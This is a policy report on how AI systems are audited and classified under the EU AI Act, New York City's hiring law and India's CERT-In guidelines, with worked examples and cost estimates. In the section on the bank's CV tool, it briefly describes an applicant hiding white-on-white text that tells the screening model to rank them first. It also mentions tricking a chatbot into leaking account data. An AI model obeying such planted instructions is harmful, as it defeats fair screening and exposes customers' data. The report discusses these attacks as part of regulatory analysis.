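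In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise internal control because it checks the quality management system only once. A system that continues to learn may become more biased after its release, for example because its own decisions influence the data it learns from. It also takes time to see whether a company follows its written procedures. The four researchers write in their own name but work for the German Accreditation Body, which has some stake in outside assessment because it vouches for the competence of certifiers. Their argument is still sound, and it applies even when the provider is honest.

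Using a notified body would still leave some conflicts of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars object to the Act entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A provider that finds its assessor too strict can take its next product to another one. An outside assessor is still better than letting the provider approve its own work, because the assessor has other clients and could lose its official status.

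### Assessment by a notified body

A certifier becomes a notified body once a national authority has verified its competence and informed the Commission and the other member states, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains. Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation.

Its access increases in steps:

1. It reads the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data used for training and testing.
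2. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.
3. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only if it has exhausted all other reasonable means and gives reasons for the request.

If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for a system in Annex III. During that time, the body audits the provider periodically, may visit the offices where the developers work, and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

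Annex VII therefore changes all four features of the audit. An outside assessor would audit the call centre's supplier, could look inside the model if necessary, and would return for later checks. Internal control requires no outside assessment before the product goes on sale.

The audit also depends on the provider's size. The European Union now lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, submit simplified technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept the official form. This lowers costs, but an assessor may have to ask more questions to learn the same facts.

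A new version can require a new assessment under any of these procedures. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and certification, every "substantial modification" requires one unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. A provider that expects to retrain its CV tool every quarter therefore has good reason to describe the retraining in its original file.

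### Assessment under product law

The manufacturer of a pacemaker containing an AI system follows the procedure in medical device law, so it doesn't need separate assessments for the device and its software. Most EU product laws take their procedures from a set of eight modules, labelled A to H, though medical device law has its own versions. In module A the manufacturer checks its own product, and in module H a notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system.

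Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and found that many of them examine a product without auditing the organisation behind it. That can work for a pressure vessel, but it works less well for AI, whose behaviour can change with new data. The original Act added a check of the AI system's documentation to these procedures but no check of the quality management system. The Commission then proposed requiring the quality management check without the documentation check, and Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor could end up examining only the organisation. The final text of the amended Article 43 requires the assessment to cover both the quality management system and the technical documentation, along with continued surveillance.

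One remaining weakness is that, for regulated products, the audit procedure decides the category. A safety component is high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment of the product, and most custom-made medical devices don't need one. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions which could cause a patient's death. Medical device law puts this software in the highest class, but because no notified body has to examine it, its AI isn't high-risk under the AI Act and none of the high-risk requirements apply.

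The other weakness is that some manufacturers can skip the notified body by applying harmonised standards, even when their product contains high-risk AI. In that case they must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. How well this protects people will depend on the quality of those standards.

### How far standards and notified bodies are ready

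The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, calls it a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17. They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that before publishing a reference, it reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

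An auditor can now compare a company's procedures with an official standard, but has no such standard for testing whether the CV tool is accurate or biased.

The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the responsible committee warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Openness matters more here than for a standard on plug dimensions, because a standard on bias could in effect settle how much unequal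 treatment of job applicants is acceptable, a question the Act leaves open.

Notified bodies are also behind schedule. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, expects that the procedure for designating them under the AI Act may not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

The Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too. An authority must first have checked these bodies against some of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies, including those on independence and competence. The bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A body that covers several kinds of product has to apply only once.

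This helps pacemaker manufacturers but not the supplier of the call centre software, which isn't part of a regulated product. If the standards are incomplete when the supplier's duties begin in December 2027, and the Commission has issued no common specifications, the supplier will need a notified body under Annex VII and may have very few to choose from.

### Models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model doesn't go through a conformity assessment, even if it poses systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. The provider must also reduce risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers that hold it. It doesn't have to hire an outside evaluator or obtain a certificate, and Recital 114 allows "internal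 or independent external testing".

There are no harmonised standards for these duties. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026 and refers providers to the Code of Practice instead. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

The Code goes further than Article 55 on outside evaluation. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 working days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is practical because there are few evaluators,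 but it could also reward a developer whose terms are so restrictive that nobody qualified accepts them.

After release, signatories should also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

The Code also includes an internal check. Providers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department. Those responsible for assurance, which is similar to internal audit, tell the board whether the company's risk management works, so they shouldn't also manage the risk.

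The AI Office can also examine a model directly. It normally begins by requesting documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model) or by other means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

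The Omnibus extended the AI Office's role to many AI systems. If companies in the same group develop both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the office generally supervises the system too, with the powers of a national market surveillance authority. The Commission is also responsible for assessing such systems before sale where the law requires an outside assessment.

These are strong powers, but the AI Office will mostly use them after a model is on the market. A pacemaker can't go on sale until a notified body has approved it, while a model that can take over a protected network can go on sale once its developer decides the risk is acceptable. The most capable models therefore get their only compulsory check before release from the companies that want to sell them, partly because nobody has a settled test that such a model could pass.

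### Grading the audit itself

When a developer announces that outsiders have audited its model, the auditors may have spent three weeks sending questions or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. At higher levels, auditors have more access and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Rough cost |
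|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | One system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also test logs, samples of training data, records of computing use, safety documents and staff in several departments | The company did what it says in the areas the auditor sampled | $1 million or more |
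| AAL-3 | Several years | Also the internals of all models, safety-related internal messages and any process the auditor chooses | The company is very probably not hiding anything important | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Even a determined attempt at deception would probably fail | Several million dollars a year |

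Suppose a developer ran a dangerous-capability test ten times and reported only the lowest score. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the report. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and could notice that the score was too low. If the developer had instead secretly trained a second, more dangerous model, an AAL-2 auditor would probably miss it, because auditors at that level assume the developer isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor could find it by comparing the developer's total computing use with the training runs it had disclosed. To hide the model from an AAL-4 auditor, the developer would also have to falsify records that AAL-4 makes very hard to change.

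The levels also address honest errors. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product and miss an internal tool with far more permissions. A company may change the instructions or filters around a model after the audit, so the finding no longer describes the product. At AAL-2, auditors have to verify that the model they examine is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. When they published in January 2026, they considered METR's review of an Anthropic risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. They base the choice of level on how much harm a mistaken audit would do and how strongly the company is tempted to cut corners, rather than assigning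 a level to each capability tier.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when important assumptions behind them stop being true. This is essential because AI is developing so quickly. At METR's latest estimate, if an AAL-2 audit took four months, the time horizons of the best models would more than double during the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, reviewing again after each major release or incident, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically.

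The scheme's cost figures are guesses, which Brundage and colleagues give "with very high uncertainty". Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and would gain from more demand for audits. A level could also mislead customers, because it reflects how thoroughly the auditor looked, not what they found. A company could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit even if the auditor concluded that its safeguards were poor. A high level also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much, since a company may redact the findings, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

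Still, the levels are useful for comparing the EU's checks. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which puts its outside testing close to AAL-1. The AI Office's access to source code and internal documents could support checks closer to AAL-2, if the office has enough skilled staff to use that access.

### One model, two audits

A category also determines what an auditor asks for. Suppose the company in the earlier examples built its delivery chatbot and its CV tool on the same purchased model. The chatbot is in a low tier and the CV tool is in a high tier. The auditor might request the following evidence.

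| Subject | Delivery chatbot | CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A description and a list of its tools | Also sales material, instructions and examples of how recruiters use the rankings |
| Model | Its name, version and published documentation | Also the supply contract, the exact instructions and settings, and a way to test that version |
| Data | A sample of conversations without names | The data used to adjust and test the tool, with results for different groups |
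| Testing | Answers to 200 typical questions | Rankings of several thousand applications, part of which the auditor repeats |
| Human checks | The procedure for complaints | How long recruiters spend on each ranking and how often they overrule it |
| Records | Complaints and corrected answers | Logs that connect each application to its ranking and the final decision |
| Next audit | When the chatbot gets new powers, such as issuing refunds | After any change to the model, instructions or settings, and at fixed intervals |

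The auditor needs the model's documentation only once. If the developer reports that the model sometimes invents facts, this matters for both products. But good results for the chatbot are no evidence that the CV tool works, because the two give the model different instructions and material. For the CV tool, the auditor would check whether the model drops qualifications from a candidate's record.

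The amount of testing needed depends on the acceptable error rate. If 200 chatbot answers contain no serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.5%. A company can accept that rate when the mistakes concern parcels and a customer can phone to complain.

For the CV tool, the auditor wants to detect fairly small differences between groups. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the auditor needs about 1,450 applications from each group. With 100 from each, the chance is only about one in nine, so the company would probably receive a reassuring report even though the tool is biased.

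The auditor will also need help from the model's developer. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The CV tool's provider can use this to ask for test results or notice before the model changes. The rule does not cover the chatbot, so the auditor may have to accept the developer's public documentation. That is usually enough for a chatbot that can only answer questions about deliveries.

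Some of the most useful evidence about the CV tool comes from usage logs and interviews with recruiters, rather than from the model. If the logs show that recruiters spent four seconds on each ranking and overruled three out of 5,000, they are providing little of the human oversight described in the provider's file. The auditor should then interview the recruiters to find out why. They may have no time to read the applications, or the screen may not let them change the order.

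## Finding and correcting a wrong classification

An auditor who relies on a system's category will often miss that the category is wrong. If a company has filed its CV tool under document search, the auditor may ask the tool 200 typical questions, read the complaints procedure and leave without seeing how it ranks applicants. Someone therefore has to check the classification separately.

### How a system ends up in the wrong category

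The simplest mistake is to describe the purpose too narrowly. A provider might call its product "document management" in the technical file but promise recruiters a shortlist in ten minutes in its sales brochure. An auditor can find this by comparing the file with the brochure and customers' reviews. The output is another clue, since managing documents doesn't require giving each applicant a score.

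A component can look harmless if the assessor ignores what it is connected to. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that links AI systems from four vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Two others use that estimate, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and one to set how readily a ward alarm sounds. If the first vendor recalibrates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients, the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The warning sign is that one vendor's system uses another's output and nobody has tested the two together. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

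Staff may also use a tool for something its provider never intended. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, and human resources staff start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. The provider may never learn this, but the employer can find out from the usage logs or by asking the recruiters.

A supplier can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name or interface. The version number in the logs will then differ from the one in the classification file, if the file has one. The company could also run the same 200 old applications through its CV tool every month and check whether the ranking changes.

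A company can stay just under a threshold. A developer that reports 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP may have planned its training to avoid the EU's threshold of 10^25, or may have needed only that much. A regulator can't tell which from one figure, but it can compare figures from many models. If it found 12 models within 10% below the threshold and only two within 10% above it, developers would probably be staying under it deliberately. Companies that modify a model could do the same with the one-third threshold described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

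These mistakes aren't always dishonest. New York's state comptroller audited AI at four state agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology. These agencies have no product to sell. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that the motor vehicles department exempted its facial recognition system from AI review, although the state's guidelines clearly defined such systems as AI. The Office for the Aging wasn't sure whether the policy covered its AI companion for elderly people.

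### Self-classification in New York City

The best evidence on self-classification comes from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. But the employer decides whether its tool is covered.

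A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule conclusions based on other factors. If an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60%, the law doesn't cover the tool. Splitting the interview into two criteria of 30% each would bring the tool under the law, even though its score would have the same influence on who gets the job.

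In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have used one but decided that the law didn't cover it because their recruiters kept enough discretion. The compliance rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 had covered tools, but 6% if 300 did. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

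The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so a tool that shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women has a ratio of 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer whose audit showed 0.5 would have had a strong reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law didn't cover it. The auditor's choice of data can also affect the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let an auditor exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the choice is disclosed.

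The state comptroller later audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the city had found one case of non-compliance and the comptroller's team found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 cases were unproven, and one company could account for several, but the difference suggests that the city overlooked problems even at companies it had reviewed.

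According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. This is a serious weakness because an employer that wrongly decides it is outside the law has nothing to disclose or post. Complaints can't identify these employers if applicants don't know that software screened them. The city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, but it has a similar problem with its own agencies. City & State New York (2026) reports that the city still relies on them to say which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson said the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

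### What the mistakes cost

Suppose providers classify 1,000 of their own systems, 150 of which are high-risk. If they miss 20% of the high-risk systems and wrongly flag 10% of the other 850, they flag 120 systems correctly and 85 incorrectly. Thirty high-risk systems then go without the deeper audit, while 85 of the 205 flagged systems, about 41%, are flagged for one they don't need.

A 10% error rate produces so many unnecessary audits because low-risk systems far outnumber high-risk ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 systems were high-risk, the same error rates would make 70% of the deeper audits unnecessary.

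A stricter test for staying out of the high-risk category misses fewer dangerous systems but flags more harmless ones. The error rates below are also invented.

| Test | High-risk systems missed | Other systems wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Unnecessary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 (40%) | 34 (4%) | 124 | 27% |
| Original | 30 (20%) | 85 (10%) | 205 | 41% |
| Strict | 15 (10%) | 170 (20%) | 305 | 56% |
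| Very strict | 6 (4%) | 340 (40%) | 484 | 70% |

The strict test catches 15 more dangerous systems than the original test and adds 100 audits. At €50,000 per audit, this is worthwhile if each additional catch prevents more than about €333,000 of harm. The very strict test catches only nine more than the strict test and adds another 179 audits, so each additional catch would have to prevent almost €1 million of harm.

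If there aren't enough auditors, a stricter test can lead them to examine fewer high-risk systems. If they can complete only 205 deep audits and choose at random among the 305 systems that the strict test flags, they will examine about 91 truly high-risk systems. Under the original test, they would have examined all 120 of the truly high-risk systems it flagged. A regulator that tightens the test therefore needs more auditors or a good way to decide which flagged systems to audit first.

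Providers pay for unnecessary audits and will usually contest them. When a hiring tool wrongly avoids an audit, the harm falls mostly on applicants, who may never find out. Providers that classify their own systems will therefore tend to choose less strict categories unless someone checks.

### Written reasons and registration

The easiest remedy is to require providers to write down why they chose a category. The reasons are most useful if they include the facts the classification depends on. For example, the provider of the language sorter could write that its tool is exempt because a recruiter reads every application in every language. An auditor who finds a folder of unread French applications then knows that the classification needs another look. If the provider had written only that the tool poses no significant risk, the auditor would have nothing to check.

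The EU AI Act requires any provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption to write down its reasons and register the system. When the European Union shortened the registration in 2026, it removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. An authority in Portugal can therefore find a hiring tool in the database without learning whether it is available there.

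Registration has a larger gap, similar to the one in New York. Providers must register if they accept that their system is on the Annex III list but claim the exemption. A provider that decides its system was never on the list does not register it, so the least cautious providers may be the hardest to find.

### Reclassification by an authority

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 80* gives the procedure for handling misuse of the exemption. If a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline and take corrective action for all the affected systems it has made available in the EU. If the provider fails to do so, the authority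 can fine the provider and restrict the system or remove it from the market.

A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements can be fined even if it then complies. The maximum fine for most violations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, and smaller companies face whichever amount is lower. But the authority has to show that the provider meant to avoid the requirements, and the provider can easily claim an honest mistake because the conditions use words as vague as "narrow" and "preparatory".

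These penalties may be too weak to change a small provider's decision. Suppose a company has a turnover of €5 million, compliance would cost it €300,000, and authorities check 5% of exemptions. If the company wrongly claims the exemption, it saves €285,000 on average, because it avoids the cost 95% of the time. Even if the authority proved bad faith in every case it checked, the maximum fine would be €150,000 and the expected fine €7,500. Checking more exemptions would reduce the expected gain much more than moderately raising the fine, because a provider that is caught also has to pay for compliance.

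If the Commission's AI Office supervises the system, a national authority that suspects a violation can ask the office to act. The office must say within four months whether it will. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties if the company obstructs an investigation.

Article 80 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, but the classification rules it enforces don't apply until 2 December 2027. So nobody yet knows how often authorities will use it. In India, where Hindustan Times found no stated penalty in CERT-In's guidelines, a wrong tier may go unnoticed until a customer asks about it or an attack succeeds.

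### Spot checks of low-tier systems

Article 80 also lets an authority use the EU database to carry out checks. The authority has to choose between checking at random and checking where it expects mistakes.

In the invented example, 795 systems end up in the low tier, and 30 of them are dangerous. If an authority checks 50 at random, it has about an 86% chance of finding at least one dangerous system, but on average it would find only about two. Suppose that 200 of the 795 claim an exemption, and that 24 of the 30 dangerous systems are among them. Checking 50 at random from this group would find about six on average.

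Targeted checks find more mistakes than random ones, but they can't show how common mistakes are in the whole tier, and they miss kinds of mistake that nobody expected. A sensible authority would use most of its checks on doubtful cases and keep some for a random sample. That sample should include companies that registered nothing, which the authority would have to find through job advertisements, software catalogues or customers. The checks can be short at first, since ten minutes with a product's brochure and a sample of its output may be enough to see that it ranks people.

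### Changes that require a new classification

A correct classification can become wrong. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department starts using the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. This is very likely a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and require a new conformity assessment. If authorities follow the EU's general guide to product rules, the retailer need not repeat tests of anything the change didn't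 affect.

The original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The Omnibus made failing to do so punishable by a fine. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That is fair to the provider, but a customer who ignores the restriction then has to assess a system it may know little about.

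A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Schnurr shows how hard this test can be to apply. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, lower the cut-off for its shortlist, or use the system for every job it advertises. The supplier might install a newer model that changes the system's accuracy. Using the system for every job should probably count as substantial, since the supplier tested it only for shop work. Whether the other changes count depends largely on what the original assessment covered.

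The definition also works poorly for systems in lower tiers, such as the general-purpose assistant that recruiters use for CVs, because they never had a conformity assessment to compare the change with. Schnurr finds it unclear when the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which sell products of this kind, but the concern is reasonable. An employer whose staff use the assistant to summarise a few CVs can't be expected to produce a software company's technical file. If they use it to rank every applicant, though, it does the same work as a CV tool and should get the same scrutiny.

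Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing their own triggers. Schnurr divides the changes that can affect risk into four groups, which would make a good checklist:

- the model, such as a new version or further training
- the rest of the system, such as new tools, data or instructions
- the safeguards, such as a looser filter
- the organisation, such as a change in who checks the output.

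The last group is the easiest to miss because the software stays the same. If an employer halves its recruiting team, the remaining recruiters may stop reading the applications behind the rankings. Any of these changes should lead to a short review, and to a full classification only if a fact in the written reasons is no longer true. A serious incident should also trigger a review. A company needs a fixed review date as well, since capability grades go out of date even when the product doesn't change.

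### Changing the list of high-risk uses

Sometimes a classification is wrong because the rules are flawed, even though the provider applied them correctly. The Commission can then add to Annex III, for example by listing car insurance alongside life and health insurance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* would require it to consider, among other things, the imbalance of power between insurers and customers, the system's benefits, and whether existing law already gives customers effective redress.

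The Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses significant risks and removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Removal would end unnecessary audits for a whole type of system at once. The European Parliament or the member states' governments have three months to object to any change, and can extend that period by another three. Like the rest of the classification rules, Article 7 doesn't apply yet.

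When the Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, it considers evidence of harm, including documented allegations made to national authorities. People can complain to an authority about a suspected violation, but someone who paid too much for car insurance may not know that an AI system set the price. There are also fewer official records of systems outside the high-risk category, so the Commission may have the least evidence about the uses missing from its list.

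## The same four systems under the EU and Indian schemes

Suppose a bank with offices in Munich and Mumbai has built three AI systems on one general-purpose model, which it buys from an outside developer. The first system ranks job applicants. The second is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts and can block a lost card. The third is an agent with administrator rights over the rented cloud servers that hold the bank's records. Training the model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a hardened test network in all twelve of its runs.

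CERT-In doesn't appear to have published rulings on systems like these, so the Indian tiers given for this bank are unofficial. They are based on the factors that Business Standard reports, and another assessor could choose different ratings. The scale runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 4.

| Factor | CV tool | Chatbot | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an incident | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 4 |
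| Sensitivity of the data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scale of the data | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Exposure of the data | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing the damage | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Highest rating | 3 | 4 | 4 |

As with the clinic in Pune, each tier starts from the worst harm an incident could do, adjusted for the other factors.

### The CV-screening tool

The CV tool is high-risk in Munich. Annex III lists the filtering of job applications, and the exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply because the tool profiles people. The bank built the tool, so it is the provider and will assess its conformity itself. The bank has until 2 December 2027 to meet the requirements.

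The tool also rates as high in Mumbai. The 20,000 applications it reads each year contain addresses, salaries and sometimes medical details, which the bank can't recover once they are stolen. The tool is easy to attack because anyone can send it a file. An applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the model to rank them first. Severity gets only a 2 because the bank could redo the ranking once it noticed the trick.

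The two schemes put the tool in the same category for different reasons. The EU category exists to address harms such as shortlisting fewer women than equally qualified men. Such bias may not count towards the Indian tier because it involves no attacker, even though CERT-In's audit covers bias. If the bank accepted applications only through a secure form and deleted them after ranking, an assessor might reasonably lower the Indian tier to moderate, but the tool would be no fairer and would still be high-risk under the EU Act.

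### The bank's chatbot

The EU places few demands on the chatbot. Answering questions about an account isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the bank mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. This duty has applied since August 2026.

The Indian factors put the chatbot in the high tier because it can read the transactions of two million customers. If an attacker tricked it into showing one customer's payments to another, those payments could reveal medical bills or a secret bank loan. The chatbot can't move money, which lowers its autonomy rating. Under a worst-factor rule, the number of customers alone would make it critical.

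The bank could change the chatbot's category under either scheme without changing it under the other. If it cut off access to accounts and let the chatbot answer only general questions, the Indian tier would probably fall to low or moderate, while the EU duty to disclose would stay the same. If the bank instead let the chatbot estimate which customers could afford a loan, the chatbot would be evaluating creditworthiness, which the EU lists as a high-risk use. Its Indian tier might not change, because it would be reading the same data with the same permissions.

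### The cloud agent

The results differ most for the cloud agent. Annex III doesn't list managing a company's servers, but it does cover safety components of critical digital infrastructure, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres (Recital 55). An agent that ran those alarms for a cloud provider could be high-risk, but one that creates and deletes a bank's databases protects nobody's physical safety, so the Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to it.

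The same agent is critical under the Indian factors. One wrong command could delete two million customers' records, and the agent's rights would let it delete the backups too. Nobody approves its commands beforehand. It rates low only on exposure, because it works inside the bank's own network.

That rating may understate the risk. An earlier Indian document for technology suppliers, *oem and technology providers guidelines*, lists data sensitivity, autonomy, connectivity and impact as the key parameters for assessing AI risks. The cloud agent's data has little exposure to outsiders, but the agent is connected to every server the bank rents, so an assessor who considered only exposure would miss how far a mistake could spread.

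The bank can lower the agent's Indian tier from critical to high by keeping backups in a separate account that the agent can't reach and regularly practising restoring them. This reduces the reversibility rating from 4 to 2 and the average to 3.17, which rounds to high. Under a worst-factor rule, the agent's tier wouldn't change. Its EU category wouldn't change either, so the AI Act gives the bank no similar reason to separate its backups.

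Other EU law partly fills the gap for banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. A furniture maker that gave the same agent control of its servers would not have that duty, even though the agent could delete all its order and payroll records.

### The model underneath

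The EU regulates the model separately from the products that use it. The model's training compute is five times the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The bank has none of these duties unless it substantially modifies the model. The chatbot isn't high-risk just because the model inside it poses systemic risk.

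It is less clear whether the Indian guidelines cover the model at all. CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists them as "Artificial Intelligence(AI) Security Auditing Guidelines", a title broad enough to include models. But Business Standard describes audits of enterprises and a classification of AI systems. The factors include the autonomy of a model's decisions and the data an incident would affect, and there is little to rate on either when a model is not yet connected to anything. The bank's model therefore most likely has no Indian tier on its own.

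This changes once the developer sells access to the model over the internet in India. The online service is a system, and it may hold millions of customers' prompts, which would justify a high or critical tier. A service running a much weaker model for as many customers would get the same tier, because the tier depends on the data and not on what the model can do.

According to Carnegie India (2024), the Indian government issued an advisory in March 2024 telling companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, with immediate effect. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism. This requirement would have gone further than the EU's rules, which let a developer release a systemic-risk model without asking permission.

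### A capability tier for the same systems

A regulator that sorted AI systems only by capability could use OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as its top tier. The bank's model would fall in that tier, and so would every product built on the model if the regulator gave products the same grade as their underlying model.

| Case | EU AI Act | India (factors applied, no official ruling) | Pure capability tier |
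|---|---|---|---|
| CV tool | High-risk | High | Top |
| Bank chatbot | Transparency duties only | High | Top |
| Cloud agent | Probably no high-risk duties | Critical | Top |
| General-purpose model | Systemic risk | Probably no tier on its own | Top |

The bank can use the capability tier as a warning about the model, but not to choose which of its own systems to audit first. If it has one audit team, it would start with the CV tool under the EU categories and the cloud agent under the Indian tiers. Under the capability tier, all three products have equal priority.

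Sorting by capability has another weakness. If the bank replaced the CV tool's model with a small one that took 10^21 FLOP to train and can only rank text, the tool would fall from the top capability tier to the bottom one, although it would rank the same applicants and might reject the same women.

The regulator could instead test each finished product. A CV tool that can only return a number has almost no way to use the model's hacking ability, so it would get a low grade, while the cloud agent could use all of it. This produces a more useful order, but the tester would be grading the model together with its tools and permissions, which depend on what the bank built the product for.

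### The main differences

| | EU AI Act: systems | EU AI Act: models | India: CERT-In's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme grades | AI systems | General-purpose models | AI systems, in every sector |
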